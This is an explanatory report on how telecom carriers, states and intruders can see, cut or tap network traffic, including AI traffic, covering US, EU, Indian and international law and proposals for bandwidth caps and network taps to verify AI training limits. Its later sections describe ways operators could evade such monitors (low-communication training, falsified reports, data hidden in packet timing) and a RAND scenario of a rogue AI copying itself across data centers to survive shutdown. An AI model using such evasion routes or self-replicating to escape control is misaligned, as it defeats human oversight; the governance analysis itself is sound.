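T-Mobile largely escaped because it noticed the intrusion early. After months of searching, its cybersecurity chief and three colleagues went to a data center in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of a compromised system. Others had less success closing such gaps. Gallagher (2026) reports in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that the government had been warned four years earlier of "perilous" weaknesses in the country's networks.

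In August 2026, a bipartisan report from the US House of Representatives found that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment and network connections in the United States, despite years of efforts to remove them. Constantin (2026) writes in *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says* that the report ties this presence to the Salt Typhoon hackers. DiMolfetta (2026) describes more limited evidence in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*: one of the networks appeared in routes to the hackers' servers. Traffic can cross a network without its owner's involvement, so this alone does not show that the carrier took part in the hacking.

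None of these accounts mentions AI traffic. But AT&T and Verizon both supply fiber to Amazon, so the hackers got into companies that connect AI data centers.

### What a carrier, a state and an intruder can each see

A user's access provider knows which subscriber is behind each connection. It can see that the subscriber uses a particular chatbot, and could try to guess the topics from the sizes and timing of the packets. If the subscriber uses a VPN, the provider sees only a connection to the VPN's server, although some of the pattern in packet sizes and timing may remain. A carrier between data centers can easily measure the load on lit capacity, but it has to tap dark fiber to learn anything from the traffic there. The carrier may learn more from its orders, since few customers other than AI companies need hundreds of fiber pairs between two sites.

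A state can combine several carriers' records with what it sees at the national gateway, and in many countries it can order carriers to help. It can then follow one person across home, work and mobile connections, which would make up for some of the errors in any single guess about that person's encrypted traffic. A state looking for large training runs can also use sources outside the network, such as building permits and electricity use.

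An intruder sees only what passes through the systems it has broken into, and has to get the data out unnoticed. A single fiber pair at 51.2 Tbps carries about 550 petabytes a day, far too much to copy secretly. Records of who communicated with whom are much smaller, and are the kind of data Salt Typhoon took from phone companies. An intruder, carrier or state would need the keys or access to a machine at either end to read properly encrypted AI traffic.

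## What does the law let states and carriers do to AI traffic?

Carriers have considerable legal freedom over private links between data centers, where their main obligations come from contracts. European rules and some US state laws restrict what they may do to the public's internet traffic, but US federal rules no longer do. Governments have much broader powers. They can order carriers to suspend service, withhold the licenses that carriers and cable owners need, and compel companies to help with surveillance. No government is publicly known to have used these powers to stop an AI cluster, although US licensing changed where a cable partly owned by Google and Meta comes ashore.

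### When a carrier has to serve everyone

A common carrier is a company that offers transport or communication to the public and must accept all customers on reasonable terms. The duty began with businesses such as ferries and inns, and the US Communications Act of 1934 applies it to telecommunications. Section 201 of the act requires a carrier's charges and practices to be just and reasonable, and section 202 forbids unreasonable discrimination between customers. A customer can complain to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, or sue for damages.

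The same company can be a common carrier for one service and not for another. If it negotiates a separate contract with each customer, it is a private carrier for that service and can choose whom to serve. In 1994 a federal appeals court applied this distinction to dark fiber in *Southwestern Bell v. FCC*. The FCC had treated dark fiber as a common carrier service, and several regional telephone companies wanted to stop offering it. The court ruled that filing individually negotiated contracts with the FCC did not turn them into an offer to the public.

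The big AI fiber deals look like private carriage by this test, since Lumen and Zayo negotiate each one individually. If a carrier cut such a link, the customer would have to rely on its contract, or on its property right if it held a strong indefeasible right of use. The FCC would probably have no role. A business that buys a standard lit circuit on published terms has a better argument that the carrier owes it common carrier duties.

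### Net neutrality in the United States

Net neutrality is the principle that an internet provider should not block, slow or favor particular services. The FCC adopted net neutrality rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and brought them back in April 2024. The Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit struck down the 2024 rules on January 2, 2025.

The case depended on two definitions in the Communications Act. A company is a common carrier if it provides a "telecommunications service", which transmits the customer's information unchanged, but not if it provides an "information service", which lets the customer retrieve, store or process information. The court held that broadband is an information service because it lets customers retrieve information from elsewhere. Earlier courts had accepted whichever reading of the act the FCC chose, but the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in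 2024. A future FCC therefore can't easily restore the rules without a new law from Congress. The groups that had defended the rules decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court.

Under federal communications law, an American broadband company may now slow one chatbot or charge an AI company for faster delivery, as long as it discloses the practice. California still forbids both under a 2018 law that survived a challenge in a federal appeals court, and several other states have their own rules. No large American provider is known to have throttled an AI service.

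The 2024 rules would not have protected a training run in any case, because they covered only mass-market broadband that reaches substantially the whole internet. A private circuit between two data centers is not a mass-market service, and it connects only those two sites.

### The European Union's open internet rules

Since 2016, the EU's Open Internet Regulation has required internet access providers to treat all traffic equally, whatever its sender, receiver or content. They may manage traffic for technical reasons but not commercial ones. If a French provider slowed ChatGPT to promote its own chatbot, for example, the national regulator could order it to stop.

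The EU's open internet rules let providers block or slow particular services only to comply with the law, protect the network's security, or deal with exceptional congestion. The first exception gives governments wide discretion to order blocking. In March 2022 the EU ordered providers to block the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik, and the open internet rules did not prevent this. A similar order against an AI service would have to respect fundamental rights, and a court could review it.

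European authorities have found it easier to act against the AI company than through carriers. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users for about four weeks, and carriers received no order.

Like the former American rules, the regulation covers publicly available internet access services, not private links between data centers. If a carrier throttled such a link in Frankfurt, the AI company using it would have little recourse beyond its contract, much as it would in Ohio.

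### Section 706: the president's power to close networks

Section 706 of the Communications Act is the broadest American power to cut communications. (It is unrelated to section 706 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which concerns the spread of broadband.) The 1934 version let the president close or take over radio stations in a war or other national emergency. In January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Congress extended the power to telephone and telegraph networks.

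The law sets stricter conditions for wire networks than for radio. The president must first proclaim "a state or threat of war involving the United States" and consider the step necessary for national security and defense. The president may then suspend the FCC's rules, close "any facility or station for wire communication", or have a government department take it over. The owner is entitled to compensation for a takeover. The power expires no later than six months after the war or threat ends.

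Lawyers disagree about whether this power reaches the internet. The act defines wire communication as transmission "by wire, cable, or other like connection", along with related equipment and services. Read literally, that includes a fiber between two data centers. The definition doesn't depend on common carriage, so the ruling that broadband is an information service would not settle the matter. In 2010, opponents of a Senate cybersecurity bill called it an "internet kill switch", but its sponsors argued that section 706 already let the president shut down parts of the internet and that their bill would narrow the power.

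But Congress was thinking of telephones and telegraphs in 1942. Courts have recently been reluctant to find sweeping economic powers in old statutes that don't clearly grant them. Closing networks used by hundreds of millions of people would also raise free speech objections. These arguments are much stronger against a national shutdown than against an order to close one private link, which would affect a single company and little speech. Chips are harder to fit into the definition, because they compute rather than transmit.

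No judge has to approve the order in advance. A company could sue afterwards, but courts usually defer to presidents on war and national security. The act also lets Congress end the wire power early by passing a resolution without the president's signature, but a 1983 Supreme Court decision against legislative vetoes of this kind makes that check doubtful. In 2020, members of both houses introduced bills to repeal section 706, but none became law. No president has used section 706 against the internet or AI infrastructure.

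### What international law allows

The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, is a treaty that nearly every state has joined. Article 34 lets a state cut off any private communication that appears dangerous to its security or contrary to its laws, public order or decency. The state must follow its own national law but does not need anyone else's consent.

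Article 35 goes further and lets a state suspend international service altogether, or only with certain countries or for certain kinds of traffic, provided that it immediately notifies the other members. The suspension may cover traffic that is "outgoing, incoming or in transit", so a country between an AI data center and its users can invoke the article even if neither is on its territory. Under Article 36, states accept no liability to users for damages.

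The ITU cannot overrule a suspension. States can take a dispute to arbitration, but users and AI companies cannot. Human rights treaties are a stronger limit on paper because they require restrictions on expression to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. Iran is a party to the main one and still kept most of its population offline for 88 days. International law therefore affects how a state must justify a shutdown more than whether it can carry one out.

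### India's suspension rules

India has one of the most detailed procedures for shutting down the internet. The current rules, from November 2024, replaced a set from 2017. The top civil servant in the national or a state home ministry can order a suspension in a public emergency or for public safety. In urgent cases a less senior official can do so, but the order lapses unless the top official confirms it within 24 hours. An order must give reasons, specify the area and last no more than 15 days, though the government can then issue another.

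A committee of senior officials has to examine each order within five working days. The courts are a more independent check, since the committee's members belong to the same government. In January 2020 the Supreme Court ruled in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* that the government could not suspend the internet indefinitely and had to publish its orders so that people could challenge them. The case concerned Kashmir, where the authorities had cut all internet service in August 2019. Even after the ruling, mobile users there had only 2G data until February 2021, which is too slow for video but fast enough for a text chatbot's answers.

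India's shutdown orders have mostly targeted mobile internet in particular districts, but the underlying law, passed in 2023, lets the government suspend any class of telecommunication service. That could include a leased line to a data center, though no such order against an AI cluster is publicly known.

### Control through licenses

A state that licenses carriers can exclude one without declaring an emergency. Under section 214 of the Communications Act, a carrier needs the FCC's permission to build or operate an interstate line. In 1999 the FCC gave every domestic carrier this permission in advance ("blanket authority"), but carriers must still apply to provide international service.

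The FCC has used this power against several Chinese state-owned carriers. It refused an application from China Mobile's American subsidiary in 2019. In 2021 and 2022 it revoked the authority of China Telecom Americas, China Unicom Americas, and two smaller companies, Pacific Networks and ComNet. All four challenged the revocations in federal appeals courts and lost. The FCC had found that they had opportunities to "access, monitor, store, disrupt, and/or misroute U.S. communications", which covers most of what anyone controlling a link can do. It also cited long periods in which China Telecom's network had misrouted American traffic. The companies deny being a security threat.

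The companies did not leave the United States, however. The revocations did not cover all of their affiliates, and section 214, as the FCC currently interprets it, does not cover Internet Protocol-based services. The companies could therefore keep running data centers and points of presence (PoPs), where a network keeps equipment to connect with other networks, often at an internet exchange point. China Telecom Americas still connects more than 30 American internet providers to China and nearby countries, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trade Groups Don’t Want Broad Interconnection Ban for Chinese Firms* (2026).

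### The April 2026 interconnection proposal

On April 30, 2026, the FCC voted unanimously to seek comment on closing this gap. *Protecting Against National Security Threats in Domestic Telecommunications Service* (2026) concerns companies on the FCC's "Covered List", which names communications equipment and services that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. The list includes the three big Chinese carriers and the equipment makers Huawei and ZTE.

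Press reports often describe the whole package as a proposed ban, but the FCC committed itself to some parts much more than others:

| Measure | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Take away listed companies' blanket authority for domestic service | Proposed |
| Treat interconnection with companies excluded on security grounds as an unlawful practice | Tentative conclusion |
| Ban interconnection with data centers and PoPs that listed companies own or operate | Question for comment |
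| Ban interconnection with networks that install listed equipment after its listing | Question for comment |
| Bar holders of many kinds of FCC license from dealing with some listed companies in the United States | Question for comment |

The FCC bases its tentative conclusion on section 201, which requires carriers' practices to be reasonable. It reasons that connecting with an excluded company is not a reasonable practice if it endangers national security. However, section 251 requires carriers to interconnect with "other telecommunications carriers". The FCC would read that phrase as leaving out companies that have lost their authority for security reasons, so section 251 would not require carriers to connect with them.

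FDD (2026), a comment by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, supports the plan. It argues that the appeals court's decision against China Unicom and the FCC's earlier security orders give the agency a firm legal basis. That argument is convincing for revoking a company's own authority, but less so for telling other companies whom they may connect with, which the court did not have to decide. Most of the traffic at a PoP is internet traffic, and the FCC itself says that section 214 doesn't reach Internet Protocol services, so carriers could argue that peering is outside the rule altogether. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *FCC Proposes Limits on Section 214 Authority* (2026), warns that final rules could cover interconnection agreements that the proposal leaves out.

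### Objections to the proposal

American trade groups supported barring listed companies from selling telecommunications service but opposed most of the additional measures. CTIA, which represents the wireless industry, warned that a ban on indirect connections could stop traffic from entering or leaving the United States, "effectively walling us off from parts of the world". INCOMPAS, a group of technology companies and smaller carriers, argued that a ban would not reduce demand for communication with China.

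China Unicom's American unit called the Chinese carriers the main gateways for traffic between the United States and China and said a ban would "fundamentally fracture" part of the global network. Shepardson, in *China Unicom warns planned US crackdown could disrupt global communications*, also reports that USTelecom, whose members include AT&T and Verizon, told the FCC a ban could push traffic through less accountable foreign intermediaries and give American carriers less visibility into risky traffic. China Unicom has an obvious interest in the outcome. The American carriers' objections are more credible because some of these carriers compete with the companies they would have to disconnect, though they would also bear the cost of the change.

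The likely damage depends on what "interconnection" means, which USTelecom called the "threshold issue". If the FCC banned only direct connections, traffic for China could pass through a third company's network in Tokyo or Singapore, much as Russian traffic moved to other carriers when Cogent and Lumen left. China Telecom Americas predicts longer delays and higher submarine cable costs. A ban that also covered indirect connections might leave no lawful route to large parts of China's internet. A ban on connecting with networks that install listed equipment could reach much further, since carriers in many countries use Huawei equipment.

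This would have little effect on AI clusters in the United States, because their training links run over American carriers' fiber or the owner's own. It would affect Americans who use a model hosted in China, and companies with offices there. A Chinese open-weight model running on an American server would work as before. The effect would be greater on the Chinese carriers' own American data centers. Shepardson reports that a ban on connecting with them would effectively force their operators to stop running them. None of these data centers is known to house a large AI cluster.

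The FCC seems to have anticipated some of these objections. TLP's *FCC Publishes Domestic 214 Covered-List-Based Revocation NPRM in Federal Register* (2026) compares the published text with an earlier draft and finds that the FCC added questions about waivers for particular points of presence and about how narrow a ban should be. By granting enough waivers, the FCC could decide where American and Chinese networks connect instead of separating them completely.

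### Where the proposal stands

The comment period ended in July. At the end of October, bans on connecting to American networks and on operating data centers were still "under consideration", according to The Straits Times' *US plans to ban Chinese telecom firms from direct access* (2026).

On November 19 the FCC adopted a different measure, which bars the three Chinese carriers from obtaining American telephone numbers directly. *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* (Mack, 2026) describes it as part of a crackdown on robocalls and Chinese espionage. China objected (Business Standard, *China opposes ban on Chinese telecoms' direct access to US phone numbers*, 2026). The measure affects internet telephone services and does not disconnect any data link.

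If the FCC adopts an interconnection ban, the companies can challenge it in a federal appeals court. Courts have backed the agency in earlier cases against Chinese carriers, but those cases involved detailed findings about individual companies.

### Submarine cable licenses

Under the Cable Landing License Act of 1921, anyone who wants to land or operate a submarine cable between the United States and a foreign country needs a license, which the government can withhold or revoke to promote national security. Congress passed the act after Western Union tried in 1920 to land a cable at Miami that would connect with a British company's line to Brazil, and President Woodrow Wilson sent warships to stop it. The FCC now decides on licenses with the State Department's approval. Team Telecom, a group of security agencies, reviews applications with foreign ownership.

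These licenses have already affected the networks of companies that train AI models. Google, Meta and a Hong Kong-linked partner built the Pacific Light Cable Network to connect Los Angeles to Hong Kong. In 2020 Team Telecom recommended that the FCC deny the Hong Kong connection because of the Chinese government's influence there. Google and Meta dropped it, and in January 2022 the FCC licensed only the branches to Taiwan and the Philippines. Under their agreements with the security agencies, the two companies must also be able to restrict or stop traffic on the cable within 24 hours, which gives the government a way to have the cable shut off without operating the equipment itself. The same conditions could apply to a cable that carried AI traffic, although this case was not about AI.

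Since 2025 the FCC has presumed that a company does not qualify for a license if it is on the Covered List or under the control of a "foreign adversary" such as China. The applicant can overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence, for example that the benefits to national security substantially outweigh the risks.

Unlike section 706, a license gives the government the most influence before a cable exists, because the owner needs permission to begin service and will accept conditions to get it. Revoking a license later requires notice and a hearing, and the owner can go to court. Overland fiber between two American data centers needs no landing license, so this power matters little for training within the country. It matters more for inference abroad and for links to foreign campuses. Other coastal states have their own landing rules, in addition to what the law of the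 sea lets them demand in their waters.

### Wiretaps and the duty to make them possible

Most countries require carriers to build networks that the police can tap. In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires telephone companies to be able to isolate a customer's communications and deliver them to the authorities when a court orders it. In 2005 the FCC extended this duty to broadband providers and many internet telephone services. The act has its own definition of a carrier, so broadband companies remain subject to it even though they are not common carriers.

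The police can intercept the content of a communication only after a judge finds probable cause. To record addresses and routing information in real time, they need only certify to a judge that the information is relevant to an investigation. It is unclear from the statute whether this lower standard also covers the sizes and timing of encrypted packets. Researchers can sometimes infer the subject of a chatbot conversation from packet sizes and timing, so a court might have to decide whether these reveal content.

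The 1994 act exempts equipment that carries traffic for private networks, so a carrier does not have to prepare a link between two data centers for tapping. A court can still order the carrier to help with a particular tap. The carrier does not have to decrypt the traffic unless it supplied the encryption and holds the key. If Meta encrypts its own link over leased fiber, the carrier cannot hand over readable traffic, and an investigator would do better to take the order to Meta.

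Systems that carriers build for their own state's wiretaps can also help other states' hackers, as happened in the Salt Typhoon break-ins.

### Section 702 and the companies it can compel

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is the main American power to watch foreigners' internet traffic. It lets intelligence agencies compel American companies to hand over the communications of non-Americans whom the agencies believe to be abroad. McDaniel (2026) reports in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that the agencies use it on hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year. They can collect data from carriers on the internet's backbone or from companies that hold the messages.

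The attorney general and the director of national intelligence choose the categories of intelligence to collect. A special court approves the categories and procedures once a year but does not approve individual targets. A company that receives an order can challenge it in that court, as a few have done.

In April 2024 Congress widened the definition of the companies that have to help. The old definition covered carriers, email and cloud providers, and others with access to communications themselves. The new one also covers any service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications, but exempts hotels, restaurants, homes and community facilities. The change followed a secret case in which the surveillance court decided that a company did not fit the old definition. News reports identified the company as an operator of data centers for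 cloud computing.

The new wording appears to cover a company that only houses or maintains an AI company's servers. The Justice Department promised to use it only for the type of company in the secret case, but that promise does not bind later administrations. The change may matter less for AI services than it seems, because an AI company such as OpenAI already stores its users' conversations and can read them, so the agencies could probably have compelled it under the old definition. They would learn more from those conversations than from encrypted traffic on a carrier's cable. A landlord with access to the building but not to the encryption keys would be much less useful to them.

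### The lapse of June 2026

Congress has since let section 702 expire. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that the House failed to pass a short extension on June 11, and the law lapsed the next day. Collection continued because the court had approved a one-year certification in March, which the law allows to remain in force until it expires. Companies must still comply. Some lawmakers feared that companies would use the lapse to challenge their orders and stop cooperating in the meantime, but McDaniel found that people on all sides expected such challenges to fail.

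The certification should run out in March 2027. In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Justice Department asked Congress to restore the law before then. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) describes disagreements over whether to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill and whether agents should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. As of November 18, Congress had not decided whether to use the defense bill.

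In *EFF to Congress*, Guariglia (2026) objects to that route on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, because Congress can hardly refuse to pass the defense bill. In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, Sledge (2026) reports that two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, want a renewal before the newly elected Congress takes office. A warrant rule would protect Americans whose communications are in the collected data, but not a user in Germany or Brazil whose conversations with an American chatbot an agency had targeted.

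### The British system

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 allows both targeted and bulk interception. A bulk warrant lets an agency collect large volumes of traffic from cables if its main aim is to obtain communications of people outside the British Islands (the United Kingdom, the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man). A government minister issues the warrant, and an independent judicial commissioner must approve it before it takes effect. People who suspect unlawful surveillance can complain to a special tribunal.

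The act's definition of a telecommunications operator includes anyone who controls a communications system in Britain, even a private one, so a cloud company that runs its own link between two British data centers could receive an order directly. Ministers can also serve a technical capability notice, which requires an operator to maintain the ability to carry out warrants. This can include the ability to remove encryption that the operator itself applied. In early 2025 the government reportedly used such a notice to demand access to encrypted data in Apple's iCloud, and Apple withdrew its strongest encryption option from British customers. An AI company that encrypts its own links could face the same demand, but a carrier that supplied only dark fiber would have no encryption to remove.

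Neither the American nor the British government is publicly known to have used these surveillance powers on an AI cluster. But companies usually cannot legally reveal the orders they receive, so this is weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

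## Could limits on network links be used to enforce rules on AI?

Several research groups have proposed capping the bandwidth between groups of AI chips, so that the chips can serve a model but cannot efficiently train a large one. Most of these proposals are meant for an international agreement to halt or slow the training of more powerful models, with inspectors to check compliance. The cap would apply inside the data center, so it would need the owner's cooperation rather than a carrier's. Small experiments support the basic idea, but the cap has to be very tight to stop training methods designed to need little communication between chips.

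### From a fixed set of chips to a bandwidth cap

Kulp and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024 under the name Fixed Set. A manufacturer would sell chips in small groups, with fast links inside each group and no easy way to connect one group to another. Later that year, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adapted the idea to chips already in use.

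In one proposal, the operator arranges the chips in "pods" of about 128. Each pod connects to the rest of the data center through a switch with two settings, one for normal speeds such as 400 Gbps and one for about 1 Mbps. Inspectors, with the help of security cameras, check the switch and look for hidden cables, without needing to see the model, its code or its data. A metal enclosure around the pod can block radio signals.

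Scher and Thiergart calculated the limit from Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. During training, a pod of 128 H100s takes about 6.2 seconds to process its share of a batch. It must then send one gradient per parameter and receive as many:

405 billion × 16 bits ÷ 6.2 seconds = about 1.05 Tbps in each direction

During inference, the same pod could read about 40,000 tokens per second, and each token fits in 17 bits:

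40,000 × 17 bits = 0.68 Mbps

Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth. But a cheater would use a method that needs less, so Scher and Thiergart assumed exchanges that were 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent. That reduces the requirement to about 105 Mbps, and a limit of 1 Mbps would still make such training about 100 times slower. They also considered a cheater who spreads the layers of one huge model over 128 pods. Even with hundredfold compression, the pods could process only about 1,250 tokens per second, about 2,000 times fewer than in Meta's original training run.

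The 1 Mbps limit is meant as an illustration, and it would cause practical problems. Loading Llama 3.1 into a pod at that speed would take about 75 days, so the switch would have to allow full speed occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. The calculation also leaves out the formatting and labels that chat services add to streamed answers. By the same estimates, a pod could generate about 8,000 tokens per second. At 440 bytes per token, the highest figure in the 3GPP tests, that would take 28 Mbps, so the operator would have to add the formatting and labels outside the pod.

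### What the 2026 experiments measured

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested the idea on real chips in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. Scher supervised the project for the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how governments could halt dangerous AI development. They used two servers in Microsoft's cloud, connected by a 100 Gbps link. Each server had two A100s, an older NVIDIA chip. A program on each server recorded the traffic while the servers trained or ran several small and medium-sized models.

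| Activity | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Conventional training of two language models | 16 to 24 Gbps on average |
| DiLoCo training, with an exchange every 500 steps | Almost none, then bursts of 1.2 to 1.6 Gbps |
| Generating images, one every two seconds | Bursts of up to about 5.6 Mbps |
| Generating text | About 0.08 Mbps |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 8 Mbps, or one megabyte per second. Video generation stayed below it because the chips spend so long computing each clip. Image generation came close, and a busier image service might well have exceeded the limit. Loading a model did exceed it. DiLoCo reduced the total traffic of a training run from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts still set off the alarm. If the run took as long as the conventional one, exchanges spread evenly across it would still have averaged about 160 Mbps, 20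 times the limit.

The experiment measured traffic but not how much a strict cap slows training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that a hard limit of 8 Mbps would keep forbidden runs from finishing in a reasonable time. A rough calculation from their totals suggests that the data from the conventional run would take about 116 days to send at 8 Mbps, compared with roughly an hour and a half without a limit. The data from the DiLoCo run would take about 28 hours, a slowdown of about 20 times. That would be a serious obstacle to a run of several months but is well short of the hundredfold penalty that Scher and Thiergart wanted.

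The operator could also easily falsify the prototype's reports, because the monitoring program runs on the operator's own machines. The program took a reading only every 15 seconds and did not cover every possible connection. Four chips also poorly represent a commercial cluster, which may spread one copy of a model over dozens of chips. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) had rated data-center controls, including bandwidth limits, as free of technological hurdles. After the 2026 experiments, that rating looks optimistic for a bandwidth cap that has to withstand a determined government.

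A hardware limiter would be harder to tamper with. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the engineering firm Amodo built a prototype at about the same time. It limits the bandwidth of a single tray of chips using data processing units (DPUs), programmable processors that handle network traffic separately from a server's main processor. Sarbakysh and Moskvin cite the prototype as evidence that a bandwidth cap is feasible but give no measurements from it.

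### Does low-communication training defeat a cap?

The main objection to a cap is that training may come to need less communication. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that methods like DiLoCo make it easier to divide a large run among several cloud providers, none of which would see enough computation to report it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* finds a similar loophole in a proposed international agreement that would have required owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The agreement counted chips as one cluster if, for example, they were in the same place or had more than 25 Gbps between machines, but distributed training on unregistered clusters would still have been possible.

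Kryś and colleagues reply that low-communication training changes where a developer can put its chips but not how many it needs, so export controls and chip tracking would still work. This is a good argument for counting chips, but it does not show that a cap on the links between them would work.

A cap must be tight enough to resist evasion, and the proposed limits differ enormously. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a design that the company has not yet built or tested against attackers. The design would allow each rack of 72 chips 1 Gbps, a thousand times the limit that Scher and Thiergart suggest for 128 older chips. Lucid Computing chose this figure so that even an image-heavy service would have bandwidth to spare.

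Suppose, for example, that each pod can hold a complete model with one trillion parameters. It trains alone for 500 steps of 10 seconds each, or 83 minutes, and then exchanges its updates at 4 bits per value, so each exchange involves 4 terabits.

| Source of the limit | Limit | Time per exchange | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 1 Mbps | 46 days | About 800 times slower |
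| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 8 Mbps | Nearly 6 days | About 100 times slower |
| Lucid Computing | 1 Gbps | 67 minutes | Little or none, if the chips keep computing during the exchange |

Nobody has shown that training works at this scale when exchanges are this infrequent and this compressed. If it does, a 1 Gbps limit would not prevent it.

Lucid Computing accepts that its design would not stop the training of models that fit in one pod. The design targets only models much larger than those in service. A pod built to serve a model with 6 trillion parameters would have 13.5 terabytes of fast memory. Training a model ten times larger takes about 480 terabytes, so a single copy would fill 36 pods. The chips that share this copy would have to exchange data constantly over the capped links, and DiLoCo would not solve this because it reduces communication between copies of a model, not within one.

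The design also sends each request to a random pod, so a pod that has finished its layers cannot reliably pass the results to the pod that holds the next layers. Lucid Computing estimates that a cheater would need at least 350 times as many chips or 350 times as much time. That estimate comes from an analysis that the company had an AI model produce, and it depends on details of the installation. If the operator could choose which pods share a router, the factor might fall to about 25, so the company wants auditors to oversee the random assignment of pods to routers.

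A tighter cap would stop more kinds of training, but it would also start to interfere with inference as chips get faster. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of 72 modern chips serving DeepSeek-R1 could need about 11.5 Mbps for text alone, more than the limit they tested on two servers. Inspectors would therefore have to revise the limit with each generation of hardware, and operators would have a reason to ask for more bandwidth than they need.

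Reinforcement learning is harder to restrict with a cap because it consists mostly of inference, which the cap deliberately allows. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test it, and they also left out LoRA, a method that trains only a small number of added parameters and so has far fewer gradients to send. *Can Governments Quickly and Cheaply Slow AI Training?* concludes that limits on communication alone might hardly slow training, especially reinforcement learning. A cap is therefore better suited to stopping the pre-training of much larger models than to stopping all progress with existing ones.

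### Network taps

A cap cannot show which model a pod is running or whether the operator has described its work truthfully. A network tap could help with both. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, proposes the following procedure:

1. The operator declares which models, code and data its chips are using.
2. A tap copies the traffic on a link and computes a hash of each message. A hash is a short fingerprint that identifies the message without revealing it.
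3. The tap adds the time and a digital signature, then records the hashes and the messages' headers, which contain information such as addresses. The operator keeps the messages themselves.
4. Inspectors later choose some of the hashes. The operator supplies the matching messages to a secure computing center, which checks them against the declaration and may run the model again to see whether it gives the same answers.

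The inspectors thus receive evidence that the operator cannot change afterwards, but not the parameters or the users' questions. The operator has to trust that the tap sends nothing else, so Cankaya proposes letting the operator put an optical splitter on the outgoing fiber. The splitter would show the operator every bit that goes to the inspectors, and the operator could recompute the hashes to check them. Both sides would still have to agree on a secure computing center. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also combines special hardware in data centers with a center that both sides have verified.

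The cheapest place for a tap is the edge of the data center, where all traffic to and from the outside must pass. Cankaya estimates that a site with 200,000 GPUs would send only about 600 Gbps through this point while serving text. Even for 100 times as much traffic, the equipment would cost about $885,000, or roughly 0.01 percent of the price of a large AI data center. Taps on the links to storage would show which models and datasets the chips load, and would cost 0.3 to 0.5 percent of the total. Taps on the cluster fabric would cost 0.2 to 1.5 percent and could record only random samples because the traffic is so heavy.

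The German stock exchange already uses dozens of similar devices to record traders' network traffic with precise timestamps. The links in an AI cluster are faster, however, and hashing all their traffic takes a lot of computing power. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports tests on a 400 Gbps link. A server with a 32-core processor kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, as they often are in AI data centers, but fell behind with very small ones. A DPU reached only about 162 Gbps. Putting a server on every link would take up a lot of space, so Amodo Design plans to try chips programmed for this one task. Limiting bandwidth requires less processing than hashing, so the DPU's poor result is not evidence against the company's limiter.

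Cankaya considers hidden communication the most important unsolved problem. An operator could hide data in the timing of messages or in unused parts of their headers. A tap at the edge could remove much of this data by rewriting the headers and adding delays too small for chat users to notice, but nobody yet knows how much would still get through.

Some traffic is also hard to monitor. Many racks use copper cables, which an optical splitter cannot tap. Google's largest pods contain more than 9,000 chips, so a whole training run could take place inside one without crossing a tap placed between pods. Checking answers by rerunning the model is also difficult, because the same model can give slightly different results each time, and even a tiny difference produces a completely different hash. Cankaya therefore recommends starting with a small trial on chips that only do inference.

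### Shutting down the whole internet

Caps and taps take time to install and need the owner's cooperation. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the American think tank RAND, considers an emergency in which an AI system has already spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe. The paper examines a shutdown of the global internet as one of three extreme responses. Vox explains that people suggest a shutdown because a system that had copied itself to many data centers would survive the loss of any one of them.

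Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) summarizes the paper's conclusion that shutting down the internet completely would be nearly impossible because it is so distributed, and that the economic damage would be devastating. Iran could cut itself off through one state company, but no company or state could do the same for the whole world. Copies of the AI system could also keep running on any chips they had already reached.

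### Who would hold the lever?

Under Scher and Thiergart's plan, the switch is in the operator's building and the inspectors only monitor it. They could report a violation but had no way to slow the chips remotely from abroad. A government that wanted to leave the agreement could replace the equipment. Scher and Thiergart see this as both a weakness and an advantage, because it makes joining less risky. They compare such an exit to the American withdrawal from the nuclear agreement with Iran.

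A fixed set would give lasting power to the country that controls the supply of chips, because a foreign buyer could not easily remove a limit built into the hardware. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists fixed sets and bandwidth bottlenecks among the conditions that the United States could attach to chip exports. American companies could keep buying unrestricted chips, so the rule would hold back only their foreign rivals. Other governments would have good reason to see it as a trade weapon, even if its stated purpose was safety.

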